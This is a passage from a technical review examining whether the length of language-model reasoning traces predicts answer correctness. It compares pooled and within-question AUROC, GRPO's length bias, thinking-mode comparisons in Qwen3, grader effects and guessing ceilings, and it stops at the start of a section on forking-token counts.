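Sampling more answers per question barely changes the pooled AUROC, because most pairs still combine answers to different questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled hundreds of answers per question from five reasoning models, and about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. They studied signals based on token probabilities, not length. Their best signals ranked about 80% of pairs from different questions correctly, but only 58% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.80, about the same as the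 result for different questions.

An extreme case comes from work on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor given only each task's failure rate reached an AUROC of 0.945 when runs from all tasks were pooled, but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task.

### Subtracting each question's average

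*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, September 2025; later at ICML 2026) compared length and correctness among answers to the same question for ten reasoning models. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and two models distilled from it, three Qwen3 models, two GPT-OSS models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition problems from HARP and 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

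For each question, Feng and colleagues subtracted the average trace length from each trace's length. They did the same with correctness, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of differences across all questions. The table shows this for an invented example with one easy and one hard question.

| Question | Length in characters | Difference from the question's average | Correctness | Difference from the question's average |
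|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 3,000 | −2,000 | 1 | +0.25 |
| easy | 4,000 | −1,000 | 1 | +0.25 |
| easy | 6,000 | +1,000 | 0 | −0.75 |
| easy | 7,000 | +2,000 | 1 | +0.25 |
| hard | 18,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −0.25 |
| hard | 19,000 | −1,000 | 1 | +0.75 |
| hard | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| hard | 23,000 | +3,000 | 0 | −0.25 |

The correlation between length and correctness is −0.55 for the original lengths and −0.33 after the subtraction. The AUROC also falls, from 0.81 when all eight traces are pooled to 0.67 within each question. Some of the original signal came from the hard question having longer traces and more errors, and the rest came from differences between attempts at the same question.

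Feng and colleagues dropped questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time, because its answers to those questions didn't differ in correctness.

### Longer traces were usually worse

For most of the ten models, longer traces were less accurate on both HARP and GPQA-Diamond. A logistic regression with a separate baseline for each question showed an effect in the same direction wherever the first result was significant. The Re² experiments, with 128 answers per problem, had shown the same decline.

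There were exceptions. Claude 3.7 showed no significant correlation on GPQA-Diamond as a whole, but showed one on the questions rated "Hard Graduate". On the easier HARP problems, the results were mixed, and longer traces were occasionally better for some DeepSeek models.

The correlations were most consistent on the three hardest of HARP's six levels. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can solve an easy problem in many ways, so a detour does little harm. Easy problems also produce few wrong answers to compare.

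*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compared lengths within questions, and found that accuracy depended on length mainly for questions that the model could solve some of the time. Accuracy stayed high at nearly all lengths on easy questions and low at all lengths on the hardest, so length doesn't keep getting more useful as questions get harder. HARP's top levels are hard for people, but these models probably solve many of those problems on some attempts.

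On the partly solvable questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a right answer and fell for traces that were much longer or much shorter. Always choosing the shortest trace will therefore sometimes select one that stopped too soon.

For every model except Claude, the 16 traces came from four temperature settings between 0.3 and 1.0. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, it could produce some of the correlation between length and correctness.

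### How much of the signal survives

Feng and colleagues show the size of each correlation only as a shade of colour and mark statistical significance with stars. With this many traces, even a very weak correlation can be significant. If half of the HARP questions remained after the exclusions, each model would have 2,400 traces, and a correlation of about −0.04 would pass the usual 5% threshold. If right and wrong answers were equally common and their lengths were normally distributed, that correlation would correspond to an AUROC of only 0.52. An AUROC of 0.72, about what Devic and colleagues found for length across questions, would need a correlation of about −0.38.

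Mallappa (2026) measured this more directly in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, using 16 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model, to each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa calculated the AUROC of length separately for each problem with both right and wrong answers, then averaged over problems. The average was 0.715 on MATH-500 and 0.636 on GSM8K. Mallappa excluded answers cut off at the token limit, so they can't account for this result.

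Length therefore remains a useful signal in this model even when the question is fixed. For comparison, Althoubi found an average pooled AUROC of 0.872 for length in four reasoning models on MATH-500. Mallappa's figure exceeds the chance level of 0.5 by a little over half as much. The comparison is only a rough guide to how much of the signal remains, since the models and token limits differ.

The MATH-500 figure is also imprecise, because only 31 of the 200 problems had both right and wrong answers. Length beat a score based on token confidence by 0.130, but the 95% interval for that difference was 0.019 to 0.257. On GSM8K, 96 of the 300 problems had both right and wrong answers.

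In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a problem, the wrong answers were longer than the right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5B model and 5,910 for the 7B model. A few extremely long traces can account for much of an average like this, so it doesn't show how often the longer answer is the wrong one.

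*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) reported a much lower within-problem figure of 0.551 over six benchmarks, with 0.591 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.500 on AIME. However, each comparison mixed traces from 12 models, with up to five from each. More capable models tend to write longer traces, as Xu and colleagues found, and this can hide a relationship between length and correctness within each model. The result is therefore weak evidence against Feng and colleagues' findings.

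All these figures cover only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Among completed answers, Mallappa's model was consistently right or consistently wrong on most of the problems, so there was no variation in correctness within those problems for length to predict.

Someone who asks a question once and wants a warning of a likely error can use any signal that works across questions, even if it works only because hard questions produce long traces. Choosing among several answers to the same question requires a signal that works within that question, and even then the gain may be small. In Mallappa's MATH-500 data, a majority vote over 16 answers was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 was right on 92.5%, so a better way of choosing could have added at most 0.5 percentage points.

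### Counting abandoned steps

Feng and colleagues also examined which features of long traces are associated with errors. They first measured the share of each trace spent on review, meaning text that checks, restates or revisits earlier work. A larger share was associated with lower accuracy in most models, but with higher accuracy for Claude 3.7 on mathematics.

Review may be an unreliable signal because much of it is routine. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 1,294 backtracks in GPQA-Diamond traces. It classified 85.4% as rechecks of only a single calculation or claim, and 1.6% as replacements of the whole approach.

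The failed-step fraction, which measures how much of a trace is abandoned work, predicted correctness better than length did. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph, with one node per step and a colour marking steps in failed attempts. The fraction is the number of failed nodes divided by the total, so a trace with 20 steps, 5 of them in failed attempts, has a fraction of 0.25. It does not necessarily rise with length, because extra successful steps lower it.

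A lower failed-step fraction correlated with higher accuracy in all ten models on both datasets. Neither length nor review correlated with accuracy that consistently. This suggests that wrong traces differ from right ones more in how much failed searching they contain than in their overall length.

The measure depends on Claude's judgement of what failed. Claude did not see the correct answers and was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics, so it probably wasn't just solving the problems and marking down the traces with wrong answers. But it saw each whole trace, so a hesitant ending could have influenced how it labelled earlier steps.

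### Choosing one answer out of 64

Feng and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, then used each measure to select one. Choosing the answer with the lowest failed-step fraction beat choosing at random for every model on both sets. The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 10% on AIME, but its detailed results show gains of roughly 5–13%. Choosing the shortest trace also helped most models on AIME, but not GPT-OSS-120B.

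This is another test of prediction, although Feng and colleagues describe it as causal evidence. Any signal that correlates with correctness will improve the choice, whether or not it affects the answer. Feng and colleagues also compared the measures with a random choice but not with a majority vote, which is a much stronger baseline.

In a repeat of the test on 180 hard HARP problems, choosing the shortest trace reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. Length can therefore be a useful signal on average and still fail badly when used to pick the shortest trace. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training included these problems, but it isn't clear why that would make the shortest of 64 traces wrong every time.

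### Deleting abandoned attempts

Changing the trace is a stronger test of cause and effect. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong HARP traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each one off after a failed branch, a run of steps the model had tried and abandoned. They then had the model continue eight times from each of three versions: with the branch left in, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

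| Model | Failed branch | Left in | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The question stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain the gain. The abandoned text seems to harm the reasoning that follows it.

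For DeepSeek-R1, summarizing the failed attempt worked nearly as well as deleting it, which suggests that the attempt's long text caused most of the harm. For GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch, summarizing lost most of the benefit of deletion, perhaps because even a brief account of the failed idea was enough to mislead the model.

These results fit the early-error view better than the other three because they link wrong answers to failed searches within the trace. GRPO's length bias could make wrong answers to the same question longer, but it doesn't explain why deleting an abandoned attempt would help. Such attempts may begin at forking tokens, although the experiment did not measure entropy.

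However, this evidence supports the long search, not the idea that the trouble starts early. Feng and colleagues found little or no correlation between correctness and how early the first failed step came. Their failed steps are also abandoned attempts, which need not contain mistakes, and a wrong trace may have none if the model never detects its error. The editing experiment measured the accuracy of the continuations but not their length, so it does not show that failed attempts make wrong traces long.

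## Does the signal survive without GRPO's length term?

To test the GRPO explanation, Devic and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with GRPO, which divides by answer length, and once with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't. They used the code that Liu, Chen and colleagues had published with Dr. GRPO and changed only the maximum answer length, to 8,192 tokens. They trained both versions on the three harder levels of MATH for at least 200 steps and evaluated them at step 192, where the two had similar accuracy.

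On the mathematics problems used to track progress during training, Dr. GRPO's answers were much shorter on average than GRPO's, but only when the length limit was high enough. With a low limit, answers grew to nearly the maximum under both methods.

### AUROC before and after training

Devic and colleagues then measured how well length predicted correctness on their usual ten datasets. The table gives the AUROC of length on six of them and the average over all ten.

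| Dataset | Before training | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.538 | 0.643 | 0.683 |
| NonambigQA | 0.434 | 0.477 | 0.516 |
| SciQ | 0.592 | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.506 | 0.492 | 0.534 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.618 | 0.584 |
| FolkTexts | 0.667 | 0.637 | 0.628 |
| Average of all ten | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |

On average, length became a slightly better signal under both methods, and removing the division didn't weaken it. Dr. GRPO did better on five datasets and GRPO on four, with one tie. But length became less useful on FolkTexts under both methods, on MedQA under Dr. GRPO and on SuperGPQA under GRPO. Many of these changes could be due to chance, because an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.02 with 1,000 answers.

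Most of the average gain comes from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, the two datasets with free-form answers. Before training, longer answers on NonambigQA were more likely to be right. Dr. GRPO removed that pattern, but length then predicted correctness only slightly better than guessing. On the eight multiple-choice datasets, Dr. GRPO raised the average only from 0.576 to 0.589.

Stated confidence became a weaker signal, falling from 0.618 to 0.559 after GRPO and 0.569 after Dr. GRPO. Length overtook it in both versions, mostly because of this drop.

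### A few very long wrong answers

Devic and colleagues also compared the lengths of right and wrong answers on TriviaQA, in characters.

| Training | Right, mean | Wrong, mean | Right, median | Wrong, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 795 | 2,846 | 631 | 836 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1,003 | 1,314 | 921 | 1,093 |

The mean length of wrong answers was 3.6 times that of right ones after GRPO and 1.3 times after Dr. GRPO. The ratios of the medians were 1.3 and 1.2, so the typical wrong answer was only moderately longer under either method, and a few very long ones pulled up GRPO's mean. At four characters per token, an answer that reaches the limit has about 33,000 characters. About 20 answers of that length would produce GRPO's mean of 2,846 characters if the rest of its 341 wrong answers averaged 900.

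These extreme answers hardly affect the AUROC, because a wrong answer of 33,000 characters counts no more than one that is barely longer than every right answer. This is how Dr. GRPO could have the higher AUROC on TriviaQA even though its means were only 311 characters apart, compared with 2,051 for GRPO.

The division may still cause the extreme answers, but those answers could also be loops, which are common at the temperature of zero that Devic and colleagues used. Each method also had only one training run.

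### Why this doesn't explain the strong signal

A gain of about 3 points is small. Even after Dr. GRPO, length scored about 8 points below its average in Nemotron-7B, a distilled model of the same size, and more than 12 points below its average in the four 32B reasoning models. The two newly trained models' median answers on TriviaQA were also only a few hundred tokens long, so 200 training steps on MATH had not made them write long traces.

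The experiment therefore shows that a weak signal can arise without the length bias, but it doesn't explain the strong signal. It also doesn't support the GRPO explanation, because training with the division raised the AUROC no more than training without it.

Question difficulty could explain all of the remaining signal, because each model again answered each question only once. If a model always writes more on the harder half of the questions, success rates of 74% on the easier half and 58% on the harder half are enough to produce an AUROC of 0.59. Dr. GRPO could have removed every length difference between correct and incorrect answers to the same question without changing that figure.

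Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can affect length too. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that, on the number puzzle Countdown, answers lengthened faster and stayed longer with this division than without it. Training only on the negative advantages reproduced the extra length, while training only on the positive ones did not. The division may add length by enlarging penalties. When one of eight answers is right, it changes each wrong answer's advantage from −0.125 to −0.38. The shorter answers under Dr. GRPO may therefore come partly from removing this division.

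### Models that learned from DeepSeek-R1

The signal is much stronger in Skywork-OR1. According to Devic and colleagues, its developers used a version of GRPO without the length division, yet its wrong answers on TriviaQA were still much longer than its right ones. The true gap is probably larger than the gap between the reported averages, because the average for wrong answers leaves out traces of more than 10,000 characters.

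However, Skywork-OR1 started from R1-Distill-32B, which was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with GRPO. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that Skywork-OR1 may have inherited its length gap this way. They add that it is hard to find open 32B models that allow a direct comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

The same objection applies to the other five reasoning models in the main experiments. None of them went through GRPO, but they learned only from R1's traces, so GRPO could still be the original source of the signal.

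Inheritance can't easily explain all of the signal in Skywork-OR1, though. In the main experiments, length scored about 4 points higher on average in Skywork-OR1 than in R1-Distill-32B, and it scored higher in 26 of the 30 combinations of dataset and prompt. With the prompt that asked only for an answer, the averages were 0.720 and 0.680. Reinforcement learning without the length division seems to have strengthened whatever signal the model inherited.

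Even if a model inherited its gap from R1, the length bias may not have caused that gap, because GRPO training barely changed how long wrong responses were relative to right ones in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Training from a pretrained model

A model that starts from pretraining alone avoids most of this problem, although its pretraining text may include traces written by other models. Nohara and colleagues trained such a model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics questions with several loss functions and tracked the lengths of its right and wrong answers. They measured the gap as the mean length of right answers minus that of wrong answers, divided by the overall mean length, so a negative value means wrong answers are longer. On this scale, the gap Devic and colleagues found on TriviaQA is −1.37 after GRPO and −0.28 after Dr. GRPO.

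One comparison by Nohara and colleagues isolates the length division better than the Dr. GRPO experiment does. They trained one version with GRPO's averaging over answers and another with DAPO's averaging over tokens, and kept the division by the standard deviation in both. DAPO's averaging is a close substitute for Dr. GRPO's, because in the formula that *λ-GRPO* (2025) gives for both, they differ only by a factor that all answers in a group share.

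The gap became strongly negative with GRPO's averaging and with DRPO (decoupled reward policy optimization), which also divides by each answer's length. Nohara and colleagues conclude that these losses do too little to suppress long wrong answers. They report no large gap for DAPO's averaging, but they show its values only as a curve and don't claim that the gap disappeared.

This is the best evidence that the division widens the gap in a model with no prior distillation. It is less clear whether it also makes length a better confidence signal. Nohara and colleagues report no AUROC, and a few very long answers can produce a large gap in means, as they probably did on TriviaQA. The versions trained with GRPO and DRPO were also less accurate, so their wrong answers came from a different mix of questions.

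Dividing by length changes the relative weight of answers only if their lengths differ, so its effect also depends on the starting model. Early in training, the standard deviation of length among answers to the same question was 110% of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but only 45% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. GRPO trained the first model poorly and the second about as well as the other methods did. Removing the division may therefore change little in a model already trained on R1's traces, which makes Skywork-OR1 a weaker test than it first appears.

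### Gaps under other training methods

Other attempts to reduce the length bias keep GRPO's division and change something else. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a second output layer, which developers can discard after training, to make the sampled training answers more varied. They compared mean lengths in tokens on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Training | Right answers | Wrong answers | Ratio |
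|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, after 100 steps | 212 | 281 | 1.33 |
| GRPO, late in training | 212 | 295 | 1.39 |
| R²PO | 204 | 282 | 1.38 |

The paper presents this as a reduction in length bias, but R²PO shortened right and wrong answers by similar proportions, so the ratio of their lengths hardly changed. Most of the gap was also present after the first 100 steps. All three averages for wrong answers are imprecise because models that solve 80–90% of GSM8K problems give only 10 to 20 wrong answers in a sample of 100.

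*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) added a term to the loss that directly compares better and worse answers to the same question. Wrong answers shortened only slightly, from 748 to 739 tokens for a 3B model on AIME 2025 and from 781 to 759 for a 7B model on AMC problems. Yari and Koto give no lengths for right answers, so the gap between right and wrong answers could have widened or narrowed.

Changes in overall length can't substitute for measurements of the gap. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that answers were consistently longer with DAPO's averaging than with GRPO's, but Devic and colleagues found shorter answers with Dr. GRPO. The division can make answers longer or shorter overall, depending on whether right or wrong answers dominate the updates, as Liu and colleagues argued in explaining GSPO.

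### Longer answers that agree less often

Nohara and colleagues also found a connection between length and error that doesn't depend on the division. They trained several versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different length penalties, then sampled many answers to each test problem. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate average length. In versions that wrote more, the most common answer was right at least as often, but fewer samples agreed with it, so accuracy fell. Doubling the token limit to 64,000 did not change the pattern, so cut-off answers are an unlikely cause.

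The versions trained without a length penalty fell in this range, whether they used GRPO's averaging or DAPO's. But this compares models with different average lengths, so it doesn't show that the longer answers within one model are the ones that differ from the most common answer.

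## Does length predict correctness without reasoning training?

Devic and colleagues say length becomes a useful confidence signal only after reasoning post-training, and they describe it as absent from the chat models they started with. In September 2026, Althoubi found length equally informative on mathematics problems with and without reasoning. The disagreement matters for the four explanations because GRPO's length bias can't produce a signal in a model never trained with GRPO, while differences in problem difficulty can produce one in any model.

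### Switching reasoning on and off

A reasoning model and a chat model usually differ in many ways, including their training data and size. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose models can work in two modes with the same parameters. In thinking mode, the model writes a reasoning trace before it responds. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the software turns thinking off by inserting an empty reasoning block, after which the model continues.

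Althoubi tested eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, two Olmo-3-Think reasoning models and two Gemma-3 chat models. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 answers. The problems came from three open-ended mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA-Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten).

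The table gives the AUROC of length. The last column subtracts the fall that Althoubi reports outside MATH-500 from the MATH-500 score.

| Model | Reasoning trace | Mean tokens, MATH-500 | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, other four sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 771 | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | yes | 6,105 | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 859 | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | yes | 5,251 | 0.868 | 0.739 |
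| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | yes | 4,376 | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | yes | 5,155 | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | no | 878 | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | no | 1,200 | 0.838 | 0.727 |

On MATH-500, length averaged 0.872 in the four models with reasoning and 0.878 in the four without. Althoubi had predicted that length would be more closely tied to correctness with reasoning on. This was one of sixteen predictions written down before the relevant analyses, and the paper lists it as a failure, which makes selective analysis a less likely explanation for the result.

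However, the equal averages depend on the Gemma-3 models. Turning thinking on without changing the weights raised the AUROC on MATH-500 by 0.030 for Qwen3-8B and 0.011 for Qwen3-32B. It also raised the pooled score on the other four datasets, where each of the four reasoning models scored higher than all of the other four models.

These differences are far smaller than the average gap of about 11 points between the 32B chat and reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested. Althoubi gives no confidence intervals for the differences, which are probably imprecise because thinking makes errors rare. Qwen3-8B got about 620 of its 4,000 MATH-500 answers wrong with thinking off and about 170 with thinking on. A small benefit from reasoning is still possible, but the data show that length can be a strong signal without a reasoning trace.

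### Had the comparison models really had no reasoning training?

A Qwen3 model has still been trained to reason even when its thinking mode is off. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first fine-tuned the larger models on long traces, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and then mixed in data without traces. The smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, learned both modes from larger ones. Some effects of that training may remain when thinking is off. In that mode, Qwen3-8B averaged 5,005 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,527 for Gemma-3-12B.

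Althoubi recognizes this limitation and uses Gemma-3 to support the claim about training, describing the model as having had no reasoning post-training of any kind. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) contradicts that description. Google trained the models to imitate a larger one and then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards that included "ground-truth rewards for solving math problems" and feedback from running code. The report lists mathematics and reasoning among the aims of post-training. Gemma-3-27B scored 89.0% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for its predecessor, Gemma-2-27B.

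Gemma-3 is not a reasoning model by Devic and colleagues' definition, since it writes short solutions without a separate reasoning trace. But it learned from rewards for correct answers to math problems, and that kind of training is a suspected cause of the length gap. None of the four comparison models is clearly free of such training.

Better evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no post-training. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that its wrong answers to MATH problems were 1.67 times as long as its right ones. Bao and colleagues, who studied mostly chat models, found that solutions to mathematics problems grew longer with difficulty. Neither study reports an AUROC for length, but together they suggest that length would have predicted correctness to some extent in Gemma-3 even without its reinforcement learning.

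### Does the answer format explain the disagreement?

Althoubi proposes that both results are right and that the type of question accounts for the difference. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Most of Devic and colleagues' datasets are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and Althoubi argues that response length barely varies on these. Competition problems differ widely in how much working they need, so length can vary with difficulty.

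How well length predicts correctness depends on how much of the variation in length correlates with something that also affects correctness, such as difficulty. A wide spread of lengths isn't enough by itself, because AUROC depends only on their order. Gemma-3-27B wrote the shortest answers to MATH-500 and had the highest score.

The format explanation can be tested on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, the two datasets in the earlier study that require a free-form answer. If multiple choice made length uninformative in chat models, length should predict correctness well on these two. The table compares the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the average of the four 32B reasoning models, using Devic and colleagues' results for each prompt.

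| Prompt asks for | TriviaQA, chat | TriviaQA, reasoning | NonambigQA, chat | NonambigQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a confidence phrase | 0.608 | 0.813 | 0.513 | 0.722 |
| a confidence number | 0.608 | 0.793 | 0.531 | 0.717 |
| five best guesses | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.671 | 0.696 |

Under the first two prompts, the reasoning models led by about 20 points on these datasets and by about 12 on the eight multiple-choice ones, which is the reverse of what the format explanation predicts.

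The reasoning-trained models' lead almost disappears under the third prompt, which asks for up to five guesses, each with a confidence, before the final answer. Among the smaller models, it reverses on TriviaQA, where length scored 0.723 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.629 in Nemotron-7B and 0.666 in OpenThinker3-7B. A model might list fewer candidates, or discuss them more briefly, when the answer is obvious, though nobody has tested this. Either way, the claim that chat models lack the signal goes further than the data behind it.

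A narrower version of the proposal fits both studies. Almost any model writes a varying amount of working on competition problems, but on trivia questions the amount varies only if the prompt or the training leads the model to write out alternatives. On TriviaQA, the average difference in length between wrong and right answers was 131 characters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and more than 1,900 for Skywork-OR1. So on questions like these, the variation in length that Althoubi offers as an alternative explanation to training may itself result from training.

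### Easy and hard problems in one pool

Althoubi collected eight answers to every problem, but the AUROCs pool answers from all the problems in a set. For Qwen3-8B with thinking off, at most 0.4% of the right–wrong pairs on MATH-500 can come from the same problem, so the scores measure almost nothing about how right and wrong answers to the same problem differ.

Difficulty alone could produce scores this high. Suppose a model solves four-fifths of the problems 97% of the time and the remaining fifth 37% of the time, and always writes more on the harder fifth. Its overall accuracy is 85%, close to Qwen3-8B's 84% with thinking off, and length predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.88.

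These results therefore fit the difficulty view, which applies with or without reasoning training. Althoubi also uses this view to explain the open-ended sets, where length "tracks difficulty across a wide range".

Difficulty may not fully explain the link between length and correctness in models without reasoning training. In the Re² experiments, a chat model's accuracy fell with length even among answers to the same AMC problem. Althoubi released the length and grade of every answer, so other researchers could calculate the AUROC within each problem for all eight models. Comparing these within-problem AUROCs between Qwen3's two modes would be a much better test of whether reasoning strengthens the link beyond the effect of difficulty.

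### Graders that favour short answers

An AUROC for length also depends on the grader. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a grader's mistakes can make length look like a confidence signal.

ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Its usual form penalizes extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29. With the common passing threshold of 0.5, the grader marks this correct answer wrong. Length then predicts the grade even when the answers are equally correct.

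Random grading mistakes pull every signal's AUROC towards 0.5. Mistakes that depend on length are worse, because they favour some signals over others. Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders on four question-answering datasets. Length did about as well as other signals under graders based on shared words or on similarity between text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but it came last when a language model did the grading. Language models also agreed most closely with human judgements of 450 answers.

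Neither side of this dispute used the most vulnerable graders. Devic and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge. Althoubi used a program that extracts the final number or option letter and checks for an exact match, so extra words don't affect the grade as long as the program can find the answer.

### Unreadable and unfinished answers

The program can't find an option letter when a model gives a computed value instead, as the Gemma-3 models occasionally did. Althoubi counted these responses as wrong. For Gemma-3-12B, they made up 7.0% of responses on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0% on MMLU-Pro. They also tended to be long, with a correlation of 0.475 on MMLU-Pro between a response's length and whether the program failed to find a letter in it.

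About a sixth of Gemma-3-12B's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro were unreadable in this way. If length had an AUROC of 0.70 against the other wrong answers and 0.95 against these, the overall AUROC would be 0.74. Some multiple-choice AUROCs for Gemma-3 are therefore probably too high, as Althoubi acknowledges. The open-ended results don't have this problem, because those questions have no options to match.

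Token limits have a similar effect, because an answer that reaches the limit is long and usually counts as wrong. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, but 8% to 11% of the reasoning models' answers on AIME reached the limit, and 28% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-8B with thinking on contained no final answer. If length scored 0.80 at separating correct answers from finished wrong ones, including the unfinished ones could raise the score to 0.86.

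On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of answers reached the limit, but errors were also rare, so about a tenth of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers with thinking on had no final answer. If all such responses were longer than every right answer, removing them would shrink the advantage of thinking from 3.0 points to 2.3 for Qwen3-8B, and from 1.1 to 0.2 for Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-27B almost never reached the limit, so unfinished answers don't explain its score of 0.929.

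The 4,096-token limit in Devic and colleagues' main experiments is a more serious concern. Reasoning models reach it much more often than chat models, so it could make the effect of training look larger. The runs for the forking-token analysis provide a partial check, because they used the answer-only prompt with twice the limit. In those runs, length's AUROC was 0.7 points lower for OpenThinker2 and 2.7 points lower for Skywork-OR1, though the higher temperature may have contributed. The chat model's AUROC was still about 13 and 10 points below theirs, respectively, so most of the difference between chat and reasoning models remains.

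### From one benchmark to another

Length predicted correctness less well outside MATH-500 in all eight models. The drop in AUROC ranged from 0.079 in Olmo-3-Think-32B to 0.220 in Gemma-3-27B. Althoubi compared length with agreement among repeated answers, the probability of the answer, and a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal state). Of the four signals, length had the largest drop in six models and was within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. The probability of the answer became a better predictor in most models.

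Althoubi concludes that length is the least portable of these signals. But length needs no fitting, so the fall doesn't mean that something learned on MATH-500 failed elsewhere. The highest single score, 0.965, came from AMC, one of the other four sets. Multiple-choice questions probably account for much of the fall.

One reason is that multiple choice rewards guessing. A signal computed from a model's output can't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives a ceiling from this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. If its accuracy is a, then

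$$K=\frac{a-c}{1-c},\qquad \text{highest possible AUROC}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

The first term is the share of right answers that come from knowledge, which an ideal signal ranks above every wrong answer. The second is half the share that come from luck, because a lucky guess outranks a wrong answer only half the time. Gemma-3-12B correctly answered 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond questions for which it gave a readable answer, and c is 0.25. K is therefore about 0.18, so more than half of its right answers were lucky and no signal could score above 0.735.

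Guessing may also explain why reasoning models did better outside MATH-500. They were more accurate, so fewer of their right answers were lucky guesses. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B's ceiling was 0.902 with thinking on and 0.838 with it off. Guessing is less likely to explain the gap that Devic and colleagues found, because their chat model was nearly as accurate (66.5%) as their 32B reasoning models (69% to 71%).

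How well length predicts correctness still seems to depend on how accurate the model is on a given dataset. In three of those reasoning models, length had a higher AUROC on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

Results also differ between reasoning models on the same benchmark. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 answers by length into ten equal groups. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% in the longest group. A 7B model distilled from it fell from a peak of 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking reached 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its best. The paper suggests that very long traces are normal for this model and not a sign of trouble. That is hard to reconcile with the scores of about 0.87 for the two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, so a general rule about reasoning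 models looks doubtful.

On tasks without a single right answer, length may barely predict success. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 followed specific instructions about its output. The correlation between trace length and success was about −0.10 for instructions that required planning, 0.02 for neutral ones, and 0.18 for those that required precision, where longer traces were slightly more likely to succeed.

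## Do forking tokens explain more than length itself does?

A trace that is twice as long contains roughly twice as many of every common word. A count of "maybe" and "perhaps" could therefore predict wrong answers about as well as length does, even if these words had no part in making the trace long. Althoubi raises this objection to the forking-token counts of Devic and colleagues, which closely followed trace length in both of their reasoning models.

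### Removing length from a count

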